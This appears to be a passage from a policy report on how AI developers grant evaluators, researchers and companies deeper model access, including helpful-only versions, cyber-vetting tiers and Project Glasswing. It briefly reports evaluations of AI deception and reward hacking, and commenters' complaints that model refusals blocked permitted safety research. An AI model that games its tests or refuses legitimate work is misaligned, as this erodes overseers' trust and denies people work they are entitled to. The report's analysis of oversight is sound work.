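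Properly testing a model with its safeguards on may require additional access. An evaluator who sees only that a request was blocked cannot tell which safeguard blocked it, or whether another would have worked if the first had failed. The Future of Life Institute reports that, for GPT-5, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the written reasoning of the monitoring models. OpenAI said this let the UK institute stress-test the protections more rigorously and find weaknesses more easily.

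Which version without safeguards is right for testing depends on who might misuse the model and how. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said that it had not trained GPT-5 to excel at dangerous tasks, because it does not release the weights and considers helpful-only tests appropriate for misuse through its platform. It did run such training on its open-weight gpt-oss models. The distinction is reasonable for misuse by customers, who can reach GPT-5 only through OpenAI's service. It is less convincing for theft, because someone who stole the weights could retrain GPT-5 as easily as an open-weight model.

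### A proposal for three access levels

In a January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, and propose how much of each an evaluator should receive. Their three Access Levels (AL1 to AL3) combine access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
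| Access | Checkpoints, helpful-only versions, visible reasoning, the power to switch filters on or off | Unfiltered fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model chooses words, the filters' responses | Internal states that the evaluator can view and change, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, direct access to the filters |
| Information | The system prompt, the model's tools and permissions, sensitive topics in the training data, brief statements about internal results, details of the safeguards | Tool configurations and settings, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | A breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, data used for safety training |
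| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

The lowest level already includes helpful-only models and switchable filters. The paper bases this on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for giving outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safety mitigations for monitoring after a model's release. The paper argues that evaluators should probably get the same versions before release, because the security risks and costs are similar. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the code also lists these versions as an example of adequate access for independent evaluators.

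Charnock and colleagues match the three levels to three standards in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. "Best practice" fits the current access to helpful-only models better than it fits the testing time, since evaluators have usually had three weeks or less. AL1 therefore only partly describes what companies already do, and meeting it would require them to do more.

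The paper considers AL2 clearly feasible for frontier developers. Companies have let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data, change some settings and see word probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given British and American government testers several versions of their filters, along with the scores the filters assigned and a list of known weaknesses. AL3 has less precedent. White-box methods have worked well on open-weight models, but the paper found no case in which external evaluators had piloted them on a closed one.

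A developer can choose different levels of access, information and time for an evaluator, and more of one can partly make up for less of another. For example, word probabilities can help an evaluator with little time reach a statistically significant result from fewer samples. But some hidden faults are very hard to find without white-box access, even for an evaluator who knows everything about the training data, and deeper access is of little use to an evaluator who has no time to use it.

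The proposal is based on published reports, existing standards and expert discussions, with no experiment comparing what evaluators find at each level. The paper acknowledges that companies may privately give more access than they disclose, and that the code leaves room for disagreement over what is appropriate. Its levels are useful for describing the access an evaluator received, but its recommendation about which level evaluators should get for which models is more of a judgement.

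*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, sets out another four-level scale. Its AI Assurance Levels measure how much confidence an audit justifies, rather than what the auditor can do with a model, and they cover the whole company, including its security and how it makes decisions. The paper argues that access should be in proportion to the assurance sought. It describes the first level as the peak of current practice and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and at the highest an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. On this view, a helpful-only model is one piece of evidence among many, and an auditor may also need staff interviews and governance records.

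### What companies say they provide

OpenAI described its practice in November 2025. By default it gives external evaluators models that are meant to be public or ready for production, and it provides helpful-only models or confidential information when an evaluation requires them. For GPT-5, organisations that tested cybersecurity and biological risks used versions both with and without safety mitigations. OpenAI also asked a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model. The specialists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice, and OpenAI used their judgements in its assessments of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer.

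The Future of Life Institute's survey allows a comparison between companies. It asked for the deepest access that any external evaluator had received before a model's release, on a scale of five steps: the ordinary API with filters, the API without filters, a helpful-only or base model, fine-tuning without safety checks, and direct access to internal states or weights. It also asked on what terms evaluators could publish. These are the answers in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition:

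| Company and model | Deepest access | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model | Free for independent tests of the released model; prior approval for results from before release; OpenAI also publishes agreed excerpts and its own summaries |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Helpful-only or base model | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model | Evaluators may publish without approval once the model is out |
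| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No answer | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction; Anthropic also provided its own summary |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filters off | Google provides its own summary and has the final say over what its reports contain |

The published answers include none from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, which the index also graded. No company reported either of the two deepest steps, so none claimed to have given evaluators the access that AL2 or AL3 would require.

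The answers had changed since the July 2025 edition, in which only three companies appear. Zhipu AI, as Z.ai was then known, told the Future of Life Institute that the deepest access it offered was to models with safety filters off, and xAI said it had commissioned no external testing. OpenAI already reported giving access up to helpful-only models, on nearly the same publication terms as in December. Zhipu selected four publication arrangements, including one that committed it to reproducing an evaluator's report without redactions and another that allowed redactions. It also wrote that it "intend[ed]" to share its model with evaluators, whom it would not name, which leaves some doubt about how much testing had taken place.

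The survey has other weaknesses. The companies report their own practices, and the question covers only the evaluator with the most access, so a company could report helpful-only access even if it gave every other evaluator the ordinary product. The scale also puts helpful-only and base models at the same level. Google's place on the scale overstates the access it gave, because it removed only the filters relevant to each evaluator's subject. Deep access also does not guarantee scrutiny. xAI reported helpful-only access and the longest testing period of the five companies, more than five weeks, but did not name any evaluators or say what they had tested.

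Evaluators also have less freedom to publish than the list of options suggests. OpenAI's evaluators need no approval to publish independent tests of a model that is already public, but any user can run such tests. The most revealing tests are those on a helpful-only version, which normally stays unreleased. Under OpenAI's confidentiality terms, publishing their results would therefore need its consent even after the ordinary model had launched. OpenAI has given that consent in practice. METR published a full report on GPT-5 and wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed the report's conclusions or tone. Some confidentiality is justified, since a detailed account of dangerous answers could help people who want to cause harm. But the company being evaluated decides what stays confidential, and Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and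 publication of such assessments.

Access varied by company in 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, OpenAI again reported helpful-only access, this time for GPT-5.5, and said evaluators could read the model's reasoning if they needed to. It also said that some findings remain internal because some evaluators prefer this, including the American and British government institutes for certain tests. Meta, which answered for the first time, also reported helpful-only access. Google DeepMind still only switched off the relevant filters for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Z.ai had reported helpful-only access and the freest publication terms in December, but now said it had commissioned no external testing for its latest model.

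Anthropic again left the question about depth of access blank, but has partly answered it elsewhere. Ticong reports that in September 2025 the company said it had given government researchers non-public configurations of its systems. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says external evaluators test versions with harmlessness training (its term for training that includes refusals), versions without it, or both.

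The card also reports that internal and external experts in chemical and biological defence worked through weapons scenarios, generally with the helpful-only snapshot, and rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4, the score for insights that only a world-leading specialist could provide. The disagreement among the chemists suggests that even without refusals, how much the model helps depends a good deal on who is asking and how.

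In a test of political influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the finding inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to distinguish between strong models and measured the effect on simulated people.

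## Academics and independent researchers as recipients

Few researchers outside the AI companies use a helpful-only model or an unreleased checkpoint. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, the company reserves non-public models for "a very limited number" of testing partnerships. The programme offers other safety researchers free use of the models Anthropic sells to the public.

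Academics and independent researchers are people outside the developer who use a model to produce knowledge, usually for publication. They may work at a university, at a non-profit or alone. A professor who uses early access to build a product for her start-up is instead a company recipient. Mozilla's 2024 report similarly defines external researchers as people who do not work in-house for a developer and who work either without profit or for a recognised public-interest mission.

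A university laboratory funded by a developer is still an academic recipient if its own staff choose the research questions and can publish the results. The funding may influence them, which is a reason to disclose it. If the developer sets the tasks and controls publication, the laboratory is doing commissioned testing, although it is still an outside party.

Non-profit evaluators belong to this class too, even if a developer pays them. Mozilla's report calls research "second party" if the developer authorises and facilitates it, and "third party" if the researcher is fully independent. By that definition, METR's tests of unreleased models are second-party even when METR takes no fee, because the developer must supply the model.

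Fellows on mentoring schemes are harder to classify. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic ran its own fellowship, and that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mentored people in MATS, an independent research training programme. A fellow who works inside a company's systems under its direction is effectively staff. A MATS participant with an ordinary account has no specialised access, whoever the mentor is, but becomes a recipient if the mentor arranges for them to use an unreleased model.

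Independent researchers may not qualify for the benefits that AI companies offer to researchers. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits research credits to non-profits that do research and to people actively affiliated with a university or other research organisation. Researchers who change university have to apply again, because the credits do not move with them. Anthropic asks applicants about their team and topic but does not state an affiliation requirement.

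### What researchers need

In 2023, Bucknall and Trager investigated how much access each kind of safety research requires. They collected relevant papers published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, then added relevant papers that cited them. For each of the 66 papers, they recorded which models the researchers had studied and how they had accessed them. They also interviewed 12 AI researchers.

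| Research area | Papers | Access that some of the work needs | How the researchers reached their models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment: making models follow users' preferences | 19 | Fine-tuning of several kinds, sets of related models, details of training | 11 internal, 8 open-weight |
| Evaluation: measuring abilities and safety | 15 | Repeated sampling, fine-tuning, sets of related models, information about training data | 5 internal, 5 API, 2 open-weight, 3 mixed |
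| Interpretability: explaining how models work inside | 25 | Viewing and changing weights and internal states | 14 internal, 9 open-weight, 2 mixed |
| Robustness: resisting attacks and unfamiliar inputs | 7 | Word probabilities, fine-tuning, gradients (which show how training would adjust each weight) | 2 internal, 1 API, 3 open-weight, 1 mixed |

Company researchers used their own organisation's models in 26 of 37 papers. Academics had internal access in only one of 18 papers, and mostly worked with open-weight models. The sample leans towards company work because 30 of the papers came directly from the five organisations' publication lists. It is therefore a better guide to what the research requires than to how academics in general fared.

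Seven of the 12 researchers interviewed, all academics, said that access often determines whether they pursue a project. Some wanted to study abilities that appear only in the largest models, but the open-weight models they could run were too weak to show them. A doctoral student said that even simple sampling gets expensive when an experiment needs statistically significant results.

Eight interviewees also complained that they knew too little about the models they were testing. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on human ratings of its answers. After publication, several credible sources told the researcher that this assumption was wrong, which more queries to the model would not have revealed.

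Interpretability research needed the deepest access, but in 2023 limited access to large models was not yet holding the field back. Its methods were too immature to work on the largest models, and most researchers used small ones they could run themselves. That made opening up closed models less urgent then, but it is a poor argument for keeping them closed as the methods improve.

Bucknall and Trager proposed that developers build a "research API". It would show word probabilities, allow fine-tuning, keep old versions available and offer sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. Each project would receive only the access it needed, with the most sensitive kinds reserved for the most trusted researchers. A board independent of the developer's own research could decide who qualified.

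A company that offers a special research service might give researchers a slightly different model from the one the public uses, according to Mozilla's report. Researchers assessing a product's safety should therefore test it through the ordinary interface, and use the research service for questions about the underlying model.

### What developers offer

Mozilla's report examined six developers in 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. Four offered researchers subsidised API use. Three had documented work with outsiders before release, mostly on risks the company already considered important. OpenAI acknowledged that its outside testers for GPT-4 were disproportionately English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain. The report concluded that developers act as gatekeepers and can favour research that suits their priorities or poses less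 of a commercial threat.

Credits remain the most widely available benefit. OpenAI reviews applications for its $1,000 credits four times a year. Anthropic gives safety researchers $1,000 in credits, or more in rare cases, and reviews applications monthly. It sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and does not explain its rejections. OpenAI lists interpretability, including how models work "mechanistically", among the subjects it wants to support, but its credits do not provide access to a model's internals, which much of this research needs.

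Developers have offered larger grants to scientists who use AI than to those who study its risks. The University of British Columbia's notice *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025) advertised up to $20,000 in credits, twenty times the usual safety grant. Anthropic aims the programme particularly at biology and the life sciences.

OpenAI's largest scheme for academics is also meant for general scientific work. It began in July 2026 with a target of 100,000 researchers, and the first 10,000 were chosen by lottery, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). In November, OpenAI doubled the target and announced 50,000 new grants in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. Each grant gives one researcher and up to two collaborators free use of ChatGPT Plus, a consumer subscription. Like API credits, these grants differ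 from ordinary access only in price.

AI companies have usually granted deeper access through individual arrangements. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, an earlier inventory of company practice, reports that OpenAI let the academics Jacob Steinhardt and Daniel Kang fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023, and gave a few safety researchers the model before its release. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic had given employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research. OpenAI's early-access programme for safety researchers was an exception because it took open applications.

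In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to admit the research organisation Transluce to its offices, as well as Apollo Research. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating). In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention the stronger promise it had made.

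### The conditions attached

Researchers who accept free credits remain bound by the developer's usage rules, which is a problem for anyone who studies misuse. A researcher testing whether a model will write a scam email has to ask for one, and the company's monitoring system may not be able to tell the researcher from a scammer. Mozilla's report cites Longpre and colleagues, who found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts used for public-interest research, although enforcement seemed uncommon overall. Midjourney closed several paid accounts that researchers had used to test whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted work, and it gave no refunds.

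OpenAI tells researchers to appeal if they think it has suspended them by mistake. Anthropic does not exempt credit recipients from its rules either, but it offers two other routes. People who specialise in defeating safeguards can apply to its bug bounty, which pays for reports of weaknesses. Researchers can also ask an Anthropic employee to seek an exemption for them, but only if they already collaborate closely with that employee.

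Developers may also forbid recipients to train other models on the outputs, as OpenAI did in its early-access terms. Bucknall and Trager explain that such training is a commercial and safety concern because someone can cheaply improve a weaker model by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's answers. But a ban can also block legitimate research, such as a study of whether small models inherit faults from the larger models that generated their training data. OpenAI's FAQ on credits does not mention this restriction, but it requires researchers to follow the company's other policies.

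Review before publication mainly affects people with access to unreleased models, who may need the developer's approval to publish. OpenAI also asks people to read its sharing and publication policy before applying for ordinary research credits.

### Dependence on goodwill

A researcher who needs the same company's permission for their next project has a reason not to annoy it. They might choose a less embarrassing question or describe a bad result mildly, without falsifying anything.

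There is little direct evidence that researchers have softened findings to keep their access, and such evidence would be hard to get because outsiders rarely see earlier drafts. There is better evidence that access affects what researchers study, since most of the academics Bucknall and Trager interviewed said it did. But they were describing projects they could not do, rather than projects they avoided for fear of giving offence. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped researchers get into the company's programmes. If so, researchers have an incentive to stay on good terms with staff even before they have access.

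Researchers may also keep quiet about the access itself. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, an online essay from mid-2026, a commenter from METR said that, as far as they knew, METR had not publicly stated its level of access except for models whose evaluations it had already published. Another commenter defended such silence, arguing that publicity would lead other groups to pester the companies for the same treatment. They added that outside access should burden companies as little as possible while it depends on their goodwill. Others strongly disagreed. Only a few people took part, but the discussion shows that some safety researchers see a reason to withhold information that would help readers judge an evaluation.

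METR and Apollo Research, however, have said publicly that they needed more time to assess Anthropic's models. An established evaluator can risk such remarks more easily than a doctoral student, because a company that shuts out a well-known organisation has to explain why.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds for AI research, and Mozilla's report recommended both. Under a *legal* safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. A *technical* safe harbour protects their accounts. Researchers could register their identity and research plan in advance. If the monitoring system then flagged an account, staff would compare its activity with the plan before deciding whether to suspend it.

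The legal risk in the United States comes mainly from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are entitled to information on a computer do not break this law merely by using it for an improper purpose. According to Mozilla's report, a researcher who gets forbidden text out of a model through an ordinary account has arguably only breached the terms of service. But the law was unsettled, and the risk of a lawsuit can deter people who cannot afford a lawyer. The Justice Department has said it will not prosecute good-faith security research, but a test that makes a chatbot produce racist text may not count as security research.

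As of August 2024, only two of the six developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, explicitly promised a legal safe harbour, and only for security research. It was unclear whether any of the six protected researchers who tested for harmful or biased answers.

Safe harbours would make it easier to criticise a product that is already public. They would do less for researchers who need an unreleased model, because the developer could keep its promise not to sue them but not invite them back. Mozilla's report therefore also recommended that policymakers create an access programme run by an independent intermediary. The intermediary could choose the researchers instead of the developer, but it would need legal powers or the developers' agreement to obtain the models.

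### The case for parity

*Model access for third-parties* proposes the more ambitious "model access parity", under which selected outsiders would have nearly the same access as a developer's own staff. Candidates include evaluators, academic laboratories, forecasters, grantmakers and people working on defences against cyberattacks and disease. The essay leaves out the general public and rival AI companies, and does not focus on governments.

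The essay's first premise is that outsiders do important work that companies will not do as well, or at all. The second is that AI systems will do a growing share of that work, so the quality of a group's models will increasingly determine how much it can achieve. The third is that the best internal models will be about three to six months ahead of public ones. The essay concludes that access to models as good as the companies' internal ones might help outside organisations more than a tenfold increase in staff.

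A lag of a few months matters more if AI progress is accelerating. Let *U(T)* be the factor by which the best model at time *T* speeds up a piece of work. If outsiders are a time *d* behind, staff have an advantage of *U(T)/U(T − d)*. When *U* grows exponentially, this ratio stays the same. When it grows faster than exponentially, the ratio rises even if the lag does not. The essay illustrates this with forecasts for software research from the AI Futures model:

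| Forecast date | Speed-up for staff | Outsiders 3 months behind | Outsiders 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | About 2 times | About 1.5 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

With a three-month lag, staff would have a 1.4-fold advantage in June 2028 and a 20-fold advantage less than a year later. These figures are speculative and, according to the essay, probably overstate the gap because much outside work is not software research. The case for urgency depends on faster-than-exponential progress, but a constant gap could still be worth closing.

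The essay ranks five possible causes of a gap, from most to least serious: models that companies never release, delays before release, safeguards that restrict only outsiders, high prices or low usage limits, and a lack of tools such as fine-tuning. According to the essay, the Mythos generation might be the last that companies sold widely, though this was unlikely. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 to the public.

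The essay may have ranked safeguards too low. Its author had not seen safety researchers complain that refusals were blocking their work, but several commenters then made that complaint. One said that cybersecurity filters had become a huge problem for research on controlling untrustworthy models. Others reported that Fable 5 blocked questions about AI training, although another commenter had used it heavily for similar work without trouble. At the time, Apollo Research did not have a version of Fable without the filters on AI research. METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions, but only for an evaluation. Permission to study a model does not necessarily include permission to use it for other research.

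Security is an obvious objection to giving outside researchers the same access as staff, because every additional person with access is another target for thieves and spies. One commenter replied that companies could probably admit outsiders with little extra risk if there were only one for every five staff. Companies will also want systems that stay safe even if an attacker gets an employee's access, and the same protections would work for outsiders. This argument is plausible for access through an API, but it understates the risk if outsiders work at a small non-profit with weaker security than the company's.

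Cost is less of an obstacle in principle. The essay suggests that companies sell access without a markup and that philanthropists pay, perhaps billions of dollars in total. But computing power is scarce, so a company that sells an hour of it at cost gives up whatever its staff would have done with that hour. According to the essay, this sacrifice will probably grow as models become more useful.

Developers also worry about helping competitors. Fine-tuning tools can reveal how a model works, and Bucknall and Trager note that even knowing its size could give rivals a target. They propose giving each project the least access it needs, which conflicts with parity. Minimum access suits a study whose needs are clear in advance, such as a test that requires word probabilities. But researchers who want an AI system to help with whatever comes up next cannot list every permission beforehand.

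Parity also requires someone to choose which outsiders get access. A company could not neutrally judge whether its critics are "trying to make the future go well", and the essay's list includes organisations that monitor the companies or study how to slow them down. If developers chose, parity could make researchers more dependent on them, because a group that relied on internal models for all its work would lose far more by falling out with the company than one that had received $1,000 in credits.

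## Companies as recipients

Anthropic usually gives a safety researcher $1,000 in credits. In April 2026 it committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, which let selected companies and software foundations use a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell to everyone.

Industry access is specialised access for an organisation that uses a model to run, protect or sell something, rather than to publish research or govern. Most recipients are businesses, but non-profits can do the same work on the same terms. For example, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software (code that anyone can read and reuse), joined Project Glasswing alongside Apple and Microsoft.

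### Why developers admit companies

A developer may give a company access to a stronger model because many people depend on the company's software, and the model could help it find flaws before attackers do. The developer may instead want to test the model commercially or keep a large customer happy. Access given for security should lead to fixed flaws, and a commercial trial should produce useful feedback. Access given to keep a customer happy has worked if the customer renews its contract.

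OpenAI tells applicants to its cybersecurity programme that a purchase does not guarantee access. But a developer can require a contract before an organisation applies. Anthropic opens its two higher cybersecurity tiers only to organisations on its Enterprise plan or its API.

One grant of access can serve all three purposes. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft joined Glasswing to secure their own systems, and they also provide the model to other participants through their cloud platforms. Once the free credits run out, those participants pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they send to the model and $125 per million it generates. Anthropic could gain customers from this even if its concern for defence is sincere. Akamai, a network and security company, is in a similar position with OpenAI. OpenAI quotes Akamai as keen to evaluate the "many ways" it might use the technology,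 and the same partner programme lets Akamai build OpenAI's models into what it sells. An outsider who knows only that Akamai has access cannot tell how much of that access is for defence.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. These skills came from its general ability to write code and reason. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely by connecting to it. Anthropic had no safeguards strong enough to stop customers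 from using these abilities to attack people.

Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft run large cloud platforms, and Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA design hardware. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell network or security products. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The partners were to use the model for defensive work and share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

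Anthropic published the first results on 22 May in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), which reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. A partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

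In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

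Claude Mythos 5 then replaced the preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that access stopped for a time under US export controls and returned for a set of American organisations once the government approved. Anthropic later gave the first large count of the partners' findings, which The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes as at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic called its figures a likely undercount because they come from a survey of only some partners. It expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, an estimate that relies heavily on assumptions about the partners missing from the survey.

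On 6 October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the highest tier of a broader scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, so Glasswing is no longer a separate form of access.

### What the vetting involves

The Cyber Verification Program began as a way to give security professionals fewer refusals on Anthropic's ordinary models. Since October it has had three tiers and included Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now lists Mythos 5.2 in all three. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers. In the table, penetration testing means an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses, and an exploit is a working method of attack.

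| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Proof of identity or business registration, secure log-in |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Background checks on staff, controlled devices, evidence of past testing work |
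| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | In-depth review together with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking patches | Identity check; individuals also need a physical security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, developing exploits, controlled vulnerability research | Separate approval and stronger verification |

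An individual who applies to Anthropic shows a passport or similar document, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must show a professional accreditation, credit for a recently published vulnerability or something comparable. Smaller firms without any of these can instead show at least a year of business registration, two certified testers, public information about their services and a recent client reference or redacted report.

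The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. The Hacker News reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of 50 cybersecurity tasks. The safeguards blocked an ordinary user at the first prompt on every task. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards. On tasks like these, the filters do not restrain members of the Red Team tier, so Anthropic depends on choosing the right members and monitoring what they do.

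Anthropic keeps data on members' use by default so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for its Fable or Mythos models may use the programme internally without retention, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic still forbids extortion, election interference and large-scale destruction of data at every tier, and its safeguards on biology do not change. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

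OpenAI launched Daybreak in May 2026. CyberScoop reported then that the most capable model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was in preview and reserved for specialised work. A successor and the present tiers followed in August. SiliconANGLE described the successor as a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had optimised for advanced cybersecurity work and trained to block especially risky requests, such as finding weak points in live systems.

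As of early December, OpenAI's Daybreak Blue relaxes refusals on some general models, including GPT-6 Sol, but leaves the standard safeguards on the newest ones, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Daybreak Red also relaxes the safeguards on the newest models and adds access to GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. Anthropic offers its strongest vetted model at every tier and varies only the safeguards. In both schemes, approval alone may change nothing, because an OpenAI customer must also switch Daybreak on for particular users or projects, and an administrator at most organisations in Anthropic's programme must assign access to particular teams. This lets a company keep the relaxed model away from staff who don't need it.

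Members of Daybreak may not resell or pass on their access, although OpenAI has a separate route for security vendors. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 such partners, including Accenture, IBM and KPMG. They use the models to serve clients, who never get access to the models themselves. Anthropic began a similar arrangement for Mythos 5 in August. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the danger is greatest when a user can steer the model directly. A customer who receives only a suggested patch from a tool that runs Mythos in the background cannot ask the model for an exploit.

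Vetted access to biology models looks more like a trial with important customers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind*, the company offers this life-science research model to "qualified customers" and is developing uses for it with Amgen, Moderna and others. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that, to qualify, an organisation had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and restrict the model to approved users in secure settings. At first, only enterprise customers in the United States were eligible, and their use was free during the preview. *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened access in June to eligible organisations worldwide, including some without an enterprise account. Like the Daybreak page, OpenAI's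 *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* warns that a subscription does not include access.

### Defenders first

The public case for these programmes is that defenders should have powerful models before attackers do. Anthropic described Glasswing as giving defenders "a window of time". The argument has three premises:

1. Attackers will soon have tools of similar power.
2. Organisations with early access will find and fix their flaws before then.
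3. Those fixes will protect everyone, including people who never had access.

If attackers are years away from having such tools, there is little reason to rush early access and even less to limit it to selected companies. If the flaws stay unfixed, the head start is wasted. If the fixes protect only the recipients, early access may benefit them but do little for the public.

In June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards. That period has only just begun, so it is too early to judge the forecast. OpenAI had given vetted users access to a specialised cyber model by August, which suggests that Anthropic's lead over other developers was short, though it does not show that criminals have caught up.

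Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws that Anthropic found. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has counted 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that he credits Anthropic with finding. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that attackers are known to have exploited only two of them, and Garrity concludes that Anthropic oversold the danger. But the number exploited would also be low if defenders fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them. A count of known flaws also omits any that attackers have found themselves.

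Garrity's figure for duplicate findings seems more telling. In Anthropic's public ledger of its findings, the number marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,650 between September and November. Garrity had warned that others would find the same flaws if the reports were left waiting too long. Some duplicates may have other explanations, such as Anthropic reporting the same bug twice. But if many are independent discoveries, people without Mythos are already finding a considerable share of what it finds, and the head start from early access is shrinking, as Anthropic said it would.

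Whether early users fix flaws in time depends mainly on whether they own the code. Companies that do have moved quickly. Mozilla made 271 fixes, and Anthropic pointed to a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. This result somewhat weakens the case for exclusive access, because it shows that a company with engineers to act on the results can repair a lot with a weaker model.

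Patching has gone much worse for open-source software. By late May Anthropic had told maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after such projects, of an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Anthropic reasonably explained that it was early and that some patches are released without announcement. But it also admitted that several maintainers were overstretched and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

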